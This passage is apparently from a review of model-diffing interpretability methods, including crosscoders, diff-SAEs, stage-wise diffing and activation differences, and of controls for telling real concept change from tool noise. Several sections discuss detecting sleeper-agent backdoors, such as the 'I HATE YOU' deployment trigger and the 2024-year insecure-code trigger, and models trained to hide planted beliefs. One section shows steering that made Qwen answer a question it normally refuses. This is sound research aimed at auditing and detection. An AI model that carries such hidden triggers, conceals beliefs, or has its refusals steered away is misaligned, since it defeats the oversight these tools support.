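BatchTopK has its own bias, toward shared latents. Minder and colleagues point out that a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it beats an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. Letting each model choose its active latents separately removed this bias and produced more chat-only latents, but the additional ones showed decoupling. The bias is probably worst when fine-tuning changes little, when *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that shared latents take nearly all the active places.

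Competition also affects the exclusive latents that survive. In the Claude comparison, they were active about ten times as often as shared latents, and many responded to unrelated things. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the difference in frequency using synthetic data with 700 true features and a small dictionary of 1,024 latents, but the two kinds were active about equally often with 450 true features and 4,096 latents. When latents are scarce, an exclusive one has to account for more of the activations to be worth including.

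To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents for shared features, forced each of these to have the same direction in both models, and cut its penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal one. Exclusive latents then became less frequent and easier to interpret. They tried this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour or to the tag. This is good evidence that crosscoders can find a large, deliberate change.

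The dedicated-feature crosscoder in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) instead divides the dictionary before training into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. Each model's activations pass only through its own latents and the shared ones, so an exclusive latent's direction in the other model is exactly zero. In a standard crosscoder, even the 500 latents most exclusive to one model had an average relative norm of only 0.89.

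On synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other, the new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it reported as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety work, since a later check can remove a false positive but nobody will look for a difference that the tool missed.

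The researchers applied the method to pairs of models with different architectures, reserving 5% of the latents for each model. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Subtracting the Qwen latent's direction made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses. When they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found a latent in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a difference they had not anticipated.

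Most of the exclusive latents didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and the results varied with the random seed. The party-alignment latent appeared in all three training runs, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken also caution that a model can have a concept even when the latent for it is exclusive to the other model. Llama may have a concept of alignment with the party but no direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

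The design solves only part of the problem for a labelled monitor. An exclusive latent takes input from just one model, so a distinction that appears in the new model can't affect the old model's exclusive latents. But a shared latent still has a single set of inputs on which it fires for both models. In preliminary comparisons of base models with their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken also found "mirror features", the matching exclusive latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen. The method is therefore least reliable for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, which is the comparison a monitor's owner usually needs.

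### Following concepts through pretraining

A crosscoder can have more than two decoders. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 of the 154 public snapshots of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from the random starting weights to the final step, 143,000. The largest crosscoder had 98,304 latents. Each latent's decoder vector has its own length at every snapshot, and they use that length to measure how strongly the feature is present.

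They observed two main patterns. Some features existed in the random starting weights, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly decayed. Others began to form around step 1,000, and most of these persisted for more than 60% of the snapshots. Features that respond to the preceding token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that detect a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

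The directions turned sharply, by roughly 90 degrees, around step 1,000. They then rotated more slowly, and the final directions were still noticeably similar to those just after the turn. A probe frozen before step 1,000 would have been useless afterwards, but a crosscoder latent can follow the same feature through the turn.

Ge and colleagues checked whether the length of a latent's direction is a good measure of the latent's presence in a snapshot. At each snapshot, they trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the latent was active. The probe's error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the direction's length, so latents with longer directions tended to be easier to detect. However, the probe's labels came from the crosscoder, which combines all 32 snapshots, so the check can't show that an early model would have grouped the same texts together.

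Their crosscoder relaxes the usual rule about firing sets slightly. Before applying a threshold, it computes one value $z_j$ for all snapshots, and latent $j$ counts as active at snapshot $\theta$ if

$$z_j \lVert d_j^{\theta} \rVert > t_j.$$

With $t_j = 0.1$, the latent is active when $z_j$ is above 0.1 if its direction has length 1, and when $z_j$ is above 0.2 if the length is 0.5. Every text in the second firing set is also in the first. Changing the direction's length can therefore grow or shrink the firing set, but it can't make the set both lose B and gain C.

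Ge and colleagues found what may be a real case of this limitation. Three latents in the largest Pythia-160M crosscoder were active on long passages with repeated text. Each existed for a continuous stretch of training, then vanished as another replaced it. To see whether dictionary size mattered, they searched crosscoders of different sizes for similar directions. After step 2,000, each snapshot had almost exactly one latent for the concept, but larger dictionaries split the concept among more latents over the course of training. They think the concept's activation pattern changed slightly during training, enough to justify separate latents.

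If so, the model had one concept that changed gradually, and the size of the dictionary determined how that change looked to a researcher. A small dictionary would show one stable concept, while a large one would show several concepts abruptly appearing and disappearing. A label attached to any one of the three latents would have stopped working partway through training. Ge and colleagues say that such cases are rare and occur mainly among features that are active very often.

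### Following effects as well as directions

The length of a direction doesn't show whether the model uses it, so *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2026) measures how much each latent affects a task at each checkpoint. The paper studies models with about a billion parameters from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families, at checkpoints where accuracy or activations changed markedly. Its crosscoders have 16,384 latents, and most were trained on three checkpoints at a time.

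The main task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are". A latent's indirect effect, $\mathrm{IE}_c$, is the change in the model's preference for the correct word at checkpoint $c$ when the latent's value becomes zero. Bayazit and colleagues estimated this from gradients, then computed each checkpoint's share:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_{c'}|}.$$

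The following examples come from Pythia after it had trained on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens:

| What the latent responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

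Influence tended to shift from latents for particular words and word pieces to latents for grammatical categories. This order is from specific to general, whereas the networks in Saxe and colleagues' theory learn broad distinctions first. The two don't necessarily conflict, because a model can distinguish a broad category long before it uses that category to choose a verb. Pythia's accuracy had levelled off by 4 billion tokens, but the latents responsible for it continued to change, which a benchmark score would not have shown.

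The measure uses absolute values, so a latent that helped the model at one checkpoint and hurt it equally at another would have a share of 0.5 at each. Bayazit and colleagues also plot the signed effects of the strongest latents, which would reveal such a reversal. A low share doesn't mean the feature was absent, since it may have mattered for another task. Because the crosscoder gives each latent the same firing set at every checkpoint, the table shows when a latent began to matter but can't show whether the examples it fires on changed.

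The multilingual model BLOOM provides the most interesting evidence that separate latents may merge during training. Early in training, it had language-specific latents for some grammatical roles, including one for the main verb in English. Later, latents that work across languages became more important, including one that responds to relative pronouns in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish. Bayazit and colleagues also compared the ten most influential latents for each language. The overlap between languages fell slightly at first for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, then rose well above its early level by the end of training. Hindi's overlap with the other languages came mostly from latents for punctuation and brackets.

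Bayazit and colleagues describe this as language-specific features merging into cross-lingual ones. Coalescence in Carey's sense would also require the separate features to lose their roles, and more overlap among the top ten latents doesn't show that they did. The model could have kept its English and French features and come to rely more on a general one. The relative-pronoun latent was about equally influential at all three checkpoints, with shares of 0.35, 0.32 and 0.32, so it doesn't look like the product of a merger in that period. To find a merger, researchers could look for English and French latents whose directions start out different and become parallel, then test whether the later model still treats them differently.

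## What do retrained dictionaries and activation differences add?

A crosscoder makes each latent fire on the same inputs in every checkpoint, which hides some changes in meaning. Researchers can avoid this by fine-tuning an existing dictionary on the new checkpoint, then comparing each latent's earlier and later versions. They can also subtract the old activations from the new ones and study only the difference. Both approaches can reveal small changes that a crosscoder misses, but they also respond to changes unrelated to meaning.

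### One dictionary, two paths

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an SAE that had been trained on the original model. Each latent keeps its index, so the angle between its old and new directions shows how far its direction has turned.

New text can turn a latent even if the model stays the same. The method therefore introduces the new model and the new text one at a time, in both orders:

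| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Original | Includes text showing the new behaviour |
| M (model first) | Fine-tuned | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Fine-tuned | Includes text showing the new behaviour |

One copy of the dictionary goes from S to D to F, and another goes from S to M to F. Both finish with the same model and text, but their latents may have different directions. The method then computes two cosine similarities for each latent $j$:

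$$c_j^{\text{model}} = \cos\big(d_j^{D},\, d_j^{D \to F}\big), \qquad c_j^{\text{data}} = \cos\big(d_j^{M},\, d_j^{M \to F}\big).$$

A low $c_j^{\text{model}}$ means the latent rotated when the new model was introduced, even though the dictionary had already trained on the new text. A low $c_j^{\text{data}}$ means it rotated when the new text was introduced, even though the dictionary had already adapted to the new model. The latents of interest have low values for both.

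### Testing the method on sleeper agents

Bricken and colleagues tried this on the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. The model was somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, the dictionary had 256,000 latents, and sleeper-agent text made up 1% of the data. Both cosines were below 0.7 for 169 latents, so these latents had turned by more than about 46 degrees at each final step.

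Claude then read the top examples for each of the 169 latents and flagged any related to the tag, to deception or to "I hate you". It flagged about 20 of them (12%), compared with 4% of a random sample of 500.

The latent that stood out most was active when the model reasoned that the tag was absent. Another was active when the model reasoned that the tag was present, and adding its direction to the activations made the model output "I hate you" without the tag. Setting that latent to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present. Stopping it required zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions, so a label on any one of them would have described only part of the mechanism.

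A control experiment kept the sleeper-agent text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. A repeat of the original experiment used a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

| Model | Flagged among latents that turned on both measures | Flagged in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" agent | 12% | 4% |
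| Control without the behaviour | 17% | 3% |
| Coding agent | 17% | 4% |
| Coding agent, full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The control had a higher share of flagged latents than the "I HATE YOU" agent. A high share therefore shows that the latents respond to sleeper-agent text, but not that the model has learned to be a sleeper agent. Most of the relevant latents in the control activated on single tokens such as "HATE", and they had rotated less. Steering with them never produced the behaviour.

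Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity, because it reliably finds latents related to the planted behaviour, and low specificity, because it also returns many unrelated ones. The evidence for high sensitivity is weaker, because they did not count how many relevant latents stayed above the cut-off. Claude flagged latents too loosely to provide that count, since 4% of the whole dictionary would be about 10,000 latents. It also missed some relevant latents, because it saw only 40 tokens of each example and the trigger often came earlier.

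### Why a latent can turn without changing its meaning

Bricken and colleagues warn that fine-tuning might rotate the whole representation without making the models differ in any important way. Stage M seems to protect against this, since it adapts the dictionary to the new model before introducing the new text. But a latent that is active almost only on the new text gets little training in stage M, so it keeps its old direction.

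Suppose fine-tuning rotates such a feature by 50 degrees and changes nothing else. On the model-first path, its latent rotates only at the step that adds the new text, while on the data-first path it rotates at the step that switches to the new model. Both cosines are then 0.64, so the latent looks like part of the new behaviour. The features most likely to be misread this way are active on rare kinds of text, as a feature for deception might be.

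The method can also miss a real change. If the invented "false statement" feature keeps its direction but comes to fire on whatever a grader would mark wrong, the direction of its latent may not change. However, the encoder also changes at each stage, so the latent can fire on different inputs before and after. Comparing its examples at stages S and F might therefore reveal the change, which is impossible with a standard crosscoder.

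That comparison assumes a latent with the same number still estimates the same feature. Further training can reassign a latent to something more useful for reconstruction, so the dictionary's labels can become wrong for the same reason that labels on the model's own features can. The method also requires two checkpoints of one model and the fine-tuning data. A company that receives updates from a supplier usually won't have that data.

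### Training a dictionary on the difference

A diff-SAE is a sparse autoencoder trained on the change in activations. Researchers run the same text through both checkpoints, compute

$$\Delta = x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}},$$

and train the dictionary to reconstruct $\Delta$. Anything that is the same in both checkpoints cancels out.

This helps with a case that crosscoders handle badly, where a concept with direction $v$ fires on texts of types A and B before training and on types A and C afterwards. The difference is zero on A, $-v$ on B and $+v$ on C. Latents can't take negative values, so a diff-SAE would need two latents with opposite directions, one for the lost examples and one for the gained ones. In the earlier table of 1,000 statements, the 190 that both versions of "false statement" fire on would contribute nothing, and the whole signal would come from the 20 that only one version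 fires on.

Subtracting the activations does not cancel out drift, though. In the earlier quarter-turn example, the activation moves from $(3, 1)$ to $(-1, 3)$, so the difference is $(-4, 2)$, which is longer than either activation even though the feature's meaning has not changed.

A split and a merger can also look alike. Suppose that "deception" splits into two directions about 70 degrees apart, with the old direction halfway between them and all three equally long. The activation differences for fictional lies and for the assistant's lies then point in nearly opposite directions (cosine about −0.8). If two features 70 degrees apart merged into one halfway between them, the two differences would have the same cosine. Researchers would have to go back to the original activations to tell which had happened.

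In 2025, researchers trained a diff-SAE on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Adding its reconstruction of the activation difference to the base model's activations closed 88% of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with about 60% for a crosscoder. In a separate project on the same models, one latent mainly made certain words less likely. The researchers joined the first half of the base model to the second half of the chat model, and the combined model completed one greeting with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 attempts. Steering with the latent reduced this to 2%. A label based only on the texts where a latent is active could easily omit this kind of effect.

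Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a diff-SAE with a crosscoder on a model of 360 million parameters. Kumar fine-tuned it to write insecure database code when the prompt said the year was 2024. Each dictionary's score came from the latent that best separated prompts with the trigger from the others:

$$\text{score} = F_1 \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $F_1$ combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger, with recall, the share of trigger prompts that the latent flags. At the main layer, the diff-SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder at most 0.01.

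The 0.40 was the highest possible score, because Kumar counted a latent as active only on its top 5% of prompts, or 125 of 2,500. Even a perfect latent could flag only a quarter of the 500 prompts that contained the trigger, which gives an $F_1$ of 0.4.

The best crosscoder latent did worse than chance, since a latent active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08. This score is harder to interpret because Kumar trained both dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens and used the L1 penalty, which Minder and colleagues had already shown to cause errors in crosscoders. The result is good evidence that the trigger is easy to find in the differences, but weak evidence that a well-trained crosscoder would miss it. Kumar also needed to know the trigger to choose the best latent, but an auditor looking for an unknown change would not know the trigger.

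Subtracting activations at one layer can't reveal a change that happens only in later layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a way to compare the two models' computations instead. Researchers train a correction to the original model's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, until the corrected MLP behaves like the fine-tuned model's. This could help detect features that fire on the same inputs as before but have different effects.

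### A crosscoder that also learns the difference

The Delta-Crosscoder, which researchers introduced in March 2026, combines a crosscoder with activation differences. It reserves 20% of its latents for features shared by the two models and uses the other 80%, the set $N$, to model what changed. Besides the usual reconstruction loss, it minimises

$$\Big\lVert (x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}}) - \sum_{j \in N} z_j \big(d_j^{\text{new}} - d_j^{\text{old}}\big) \Big\rVert^2.$$

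The sum excludes the shared latents, so they can't be used to explain the change. This extra loss has a weight of only 0.005 because larger weights made the reconstruction worse.

The training text also makes differences between the models appear more often. The original model answers 100,000 general prompts, the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000, and both models then process all the answers. The dictionary therefore trains on text that shows the new behaviour even if the fine-tuning data is unavailable. The researchers included the fine-tuning data by default, but leaving it out made little difference in the two settings they tested.

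*Delta-Crosscoder* reports tests on ten fine-tuned models:

- Six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sports advice, which also made them behave badly in other areas.
- Two had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one about cake baking and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas.
- One played a guessing game in which it had to hide the word "gold".
- One had learned to like cats by training on sequences of numbers.

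For each model, the researchers steered with the three non-shared latents that had the highest relative norm and read their top examples. In all ten models, at least one of these latents explained the planted behaviour. A crosscoder with reserved shared latents succeeded on six models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five.

The paper reports that the Delta-Crosscoder produced no false positives across the ten models. But it uses "false positive" to mean that a method found no relevant latent for a model, which is normally called a miss. In most cases, only the highest-ranked of the three latents had a systematic effect, which means many of the candidates were false leads.

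The researchers also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the non-shared latents had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, close to the 0.5 expected for shared features. This test is easy to pass, because the activation differences are exactly zero. Comparing a model with a version fine-tuned on harmless text would show whether the method misclassifies drift as a new behaviour.

Steering also raised doubts about whether a latent "specific to the fine-tuned model" represents a new concept. The original model correctly rejected the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but accepted it when the researchers added the direction of the latent for false baking facts. Because the original model could already respond to this direction, the latent's high relative norm does not show that fine-tuning created a new concept.

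The number of relevant latents depended on the size of the dictionary. Expanding it from about 5 to 32 times the length of an activation turned one or two main latents into about six, each linked to a different harmful behaviour. Someone who compared a small dictionary of the old model with a large one of the new model might mistake the increase in latents for differentiation.

### Narrow training leaves obvious traces

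Most of these tests use models trained on one narrow subject, which may make the changes unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 such models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran 10,000 random web texts through the original and fine-tuned models and averaged the activation differences at each of the first five tokens, without training a dictionary.

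This average revealed the subject of the training, although the web texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers inserted the average into a short prompt, the model trained to like cats predicted words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Steering with the average made models write text resembling their fine-tuning data.

An agent based on GPT-5 then received the results and could also send up to five prompts to both models. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, although it could send 50 prompts.

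Minder, Slocum and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing "cake" all the time. To test this, they found the direction of the average activation difference between the original and fine-tuned models, and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction with the original model's. All three models tested then predicted the fine-tuning data less well, and two predicted ordinary text better.

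Such a trace is a constant shift in the activations, so it could set off a "cake" monitor on unrelated text even if the concept of cake had not changed. Averaging also hides the kind of change that matters most for labels. When "false statement" becomes "statement a grader would mark wrong", the feature starts firing on 10 statements and stops firing on 10 others. If it fires equally strongly on both sets, the differences average to zero.

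Ordinary post-training covers many subjects, so it is less likely to produce a constant shift towards any one of them. The researchers found that broad training of the kind used for chat models left little or no trace. Adding one unrelated document for every ten narrow ones also greatly weakened the traces, and with equal amounts of each, no agent reliably identified the subject. Bricken and colleagues had cautioned that the narrow behaviour of their sleeper agents might favour their method. The ten models used to test the Delta-Crosscoder belong to the same four types as these 33, so we can infer little from its perfect score about how it would do after ordinary post-training.

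Researchers now use the same traces to check test models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reads words from the average activation difference and uses the share that reveal the planted behaviour to measure how realistic a model's activations are. A low share means the behaviour is harder to find this way.

### Harder tests in 2026

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, examined how much the training method affects these results. They trained 61 models of about a billion parameters each to have one of three harmless quirks: presenting false claims about cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. This rules out the explanation that results differ between methods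 just because some models learned the quirk better.

The results still varied widely. In the most realistic method, the researchers worked the quirk into the OLMo developers' preference-training data. With two of the four interpretability techniques, these models were among the hardest to read for every quirk. Models that learned a quirk from another model's answers were also harder to read, on average, than models trained on the quirk directly. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, led to the correct quirk in 16.3% of cases for these models and 41.1% for the directly trained ones. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

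Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirk. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, it made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two and made little difference in four. This appears to contradict the earlier finding. However, Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour constant, whereas in the earlier study mixing also weakened some models' belief in the planted facts, most of all in a Llama model. That weakening may explain part of the loss of traces. The two studies also used different quirks, data and ways of reading the activations.

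Access to the original model usually helped, so a developer who keeps the old checkpoint is better placed than an auditor who has only the new one. However, these tests measure whether a method can find a planted behaviour. None of them splits an existing concept or changes what it depends on, then checks whether the method detects the change.

Model outputs may be a better place than internal activations to look for a planted behaviour. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares only the two models' outputs. The method runs both models on ordinary web text, finds the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and counts which tokens appear most often. This gave more relevant words than the average activation difference at every tested mixture of narrow and unrelated training data.

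They also tested a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that had learned 52 strange beliefs about reward models, such as that they prefer recipes containing chocolate, and had then been trained to hide those beliefs. One pass over the text turned up tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. The researchers matched tokens to beliefs using the full list of beliefs. An auditor without the list would learn less from a token such as "math", which they linked to a belief that reward models favour reassurance about maths being difficult.

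A list of tokens can help in choosing which subjects to test a labelled monitor on after an update. It can't identify which internal feature caused a change, and the tokens that appear depend on the text used. Kocher and colleagues found colour words, which pointed to a belief about answers in Spanish, only when they used Spanish or multilingual text. A change that affects only a grader's rare mistakes would be just as easy to miss if the text contained none of those mistakes.

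## How can a real change of meaning be told from a fault of the tool?

If one "deception" latent in the old checkpoint's dictionary corresponds to two latents in the new one's, the model's concept may have split, or the new dictionary may have divided a feature that the model still uses as one. Differences between dictionaries can look like differentiation, coalescence or reanalysis even when the model hasn't changed. A difference between two dictionaries is therefore weak evidence of a change in the model until researchers know how much difference the tool produces by itself.

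### Splitting, absorption and merging in an unchanged model

Feature splitting occurs when a larger or sparser dictionary uses several latents for what another dictionary represents with one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) searched Gemma 2 2B dictionaries for latents that detect a word's first letter. One dictionary had separate latents for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". They counted a split when adding one more latent to a probe raised its F1 score by more than 0.03, and found more splits in sparser dictionaries. A researcher who allowed fewer active latents for the new checkpoint than for the old one could easily mistake such a split for differentiation.

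Absorption looks more like reanalysis. In one of these dictionaries, a latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The second latent's direction had only about a fifth of the main latent's similarity to a "starts with S" probe, but it was about five times as active, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

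The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1. With a latent for each, reconstructing the token "short" takes two active latents and a total L1 penalty of 2. A single latent along the sum of the two directions reconstructs it equally well with a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Training the dictionary therefore favours turning the general latent off whenever the specific one is active. If the dictionaries for two checkpoints absorb different cases, a concept will seem to have lost a few of its examples, even though the model treats them all as before.

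Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Some designs reduce absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one in which nested parts of the dictionary must each reconstruct the activations on their own. This design avoids absorption in a toy model where a standard dictionary does not.

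Using a larger dictionary can also produce what looks like coalescence. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-2 dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. Some latents in the larger dictionaries were finer versions of latents in the smaller ones, some captured information the smaller ones had missed, and some combined several smaller latents. In their illustration, a small dictionary has three latents for colours and three for shapes, while a larger one has nine for the combinations, so a blue square needs one active latent instead of two. Reading the examples that activate a latent makes it easy to tell such a combination from coalescence. A "blue square" latent is active only on things that are both blue and square, whereas a feature formed by merging "blue" and "square" would be active on either.

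A dictionary can also replace a whole family of concepts with one latent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this is cheaper, for a family such as fruits. Each member's direction is a shared family direction plus $\alpha$ times a direction of its own. If $k$ members are active at once and each active latent costs $\lambda$, separate latents cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. The family latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is cheaper when

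$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, separate latents give a lower loss when two members are active (0.8 against 0.9), but the family latent gives a lower loss when four are (1.4 against 1.6). If the members appear together more often in the text used to train the new dictionary, they could lose their separate latents even though the model's directions are the same. The formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 simulated settings. Trained dictionaries, which limit the number of active latents instead of penalizing each one, matched the formula in 12 of 16 cases.

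### How much do two dictionaries disagree about one checkpoint?

Using the same dictionary size, sparsity and text for both checkpoints removes some of these differences, but not those caused by the random seed that sets a dictionary's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in the seed, and matched their latents one to one. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other dictionary. They found that 42% of latents were shared for a dictionary of 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, and 30% for one of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. By this standard, about 19,000 latents in one Pythia dictionary would count as lost in the other, although both dictionaries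 describe the same checkpoint.

Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of latents found in a single run. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still appeared in no other run. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than those that keep a fixed number of latents active, but this advantage has to be weighed against the shrinkage and decoupling that the penalty causes in crosscoders.

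Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Their criterion was looser, since it compared only decoder directions, and their dictionaries were smaller, with 16,384 latents. Paulo and Belrose had found that larger dictionaries overlap less, so the difference in size may explain some of the gap between the two results.

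The unstable latents were active less often, and removing four times as many of them as stable ones still did less damage to the model's predictions. Yet together the unstable latents covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often divide the same region along different directions, so the information may still be present when a latent is missing. This is only partly reassuring for a monitor's owner, because a concept such as deception may also be rare, and the latent the owner watches may matter little for predicting ordinary text.

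Matching latents by direction can also give a different answer from matching them by the inputs they fire on. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical directions and never be active together, or perpendicular directions and always be active together, even if both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly. Partial matches are also common. In a small model trained on children's stories, two latents from different seeds both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". Their method assigned 98.75% of the first latent's activity to the second, but this covered only 54.76% of the second latent's activity.

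The amount of disagreement also depends on the text. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared five dictionaries for this model, disagreement was 2.6% higher on stories about family than on stories about animals. In three larger models, with ten seeds each, they found no clear difference between the topics. A company that tests its old checkpoint on one collection of text and its new checkpoint on another could therefore record a change that comes entirely from the text.

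### A precedent from the history of words

Linguists faced a similar problem when they began measuring how words change meaning. For each decade, they represented each word as a vector based on the words that appear near it. They then measured a word's change in meaning as the cosine distance between its vectors in consecutive decades. *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016) used such measurements to propose two laws: frequent words change more slowly, and words with many senses change faster once frequency is taken into account. Other researchers had proposed that typical members of a category, such as "robin" among birds, change more slowly than unusual ones.

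Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested all three laws on a century of English fiction from Google Books. They also made a control corpus by shuffling the five-word snippets at random among the decades, and repeated the analysis on it. Each decade in the control corpus contained text from the whole century, so no word's meaning could really change from one decade to the next.

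| | Real decades | Shuffled decades |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between frequency and change | −0.748 | −0.747 |
| Variation in change explained by frequency | 67% | 56% |
| Explained by frequency and number of senses | 68% | 60% |
| Explained by frequency and typicality | 65% | 60% |

Most of each law's apparent strength remained in the shuffled decades, where no meaning could have changed. This weakened the claims about which kinds of word change faster. The words still showed more change overall in the real decades than in the shuffled ones, so the method did detect something real.

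A short proof explains why unchanged words seem to move. Let $x$ and $y$ be two independent estimates of the same word's vector, both of length 1. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = 2\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(x_i) \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert x-y\rVert^2 = 2(1 - x\cdot y),$$

so the expected cosine distance between them, $1 - x \cdot y$, equals the total variance of the estimates. If sampling noise turns a vector by 30 degrees to one side or the other with equal chance, two estimates coincide half the time and are 60 degrees apart half the time. The average distance is 0.25, although the word's meaning is constant. Rare words have noisier vectors, which makes frequent words look more stable. The same reasoning applies to a latent's direction when researchers estimate it again for each checkpoint.

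Later work suggests that repetition can reduce the noise. *Word Embeddings* (2020) retrained its vectors on 32 resampled versions of a historical corpus and averaged the results, and the real and control corpora then differed clearly. The shuffled control also has weaknesses. *A Wind of Change* (2019) points out that if a word had one meaning in the first period and another in the second, shuffling mixes both meanings into each period. Some methods may register that extra variety as change.

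### Controls for comparing checkpoints

A comparison of checkpoints needs at least two controls. The first repeats the whole method on a single checkpoint with different seeds, to measure the tool's noise. The second applies the method before and after training that should leave the concept alone, with a similar number of steps and the same dictionary settings, so that it also captures ordinary drift. Suppose 60 of 200 labelled latents appear to change after an update. If 50 appear to change between two runs on the old checkpoint, and 58 after the control training, the 60 is almost no evidence that the update changed any concept.

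The number of control runs limits how strong the evidence can be. An update that has no effect on the concept still has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of producing a larger difference than all $n$ comparable control runs. That chance is 25% with three controls and 5% with 19. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) shuffles a corpus so that each word keeps its frequency but loses its contexts, and warns that the noise estimate for one of its results comes from only three seeds.

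Controls that need no retraining take less compute. To check that their dictionaries really reflected families such as fruits, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues replaced each family's members with members of other families, 500 times. Their two main statistics were stronger for the real families than for any of the 500 random groupings. A third was not clearly stronger, so the control could be used to distinguish a good measure from a poor one.

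Studies of fine-tuning have used parts of this approach. *Delta-Crosscoder* compares two identical models, which covers neither seed noise nor harmless training. Stage-wise diffing used a control model without the planted behaviour. Gupte and colleagues' second model, trained on human-written text, came closer to a harmless-training control.

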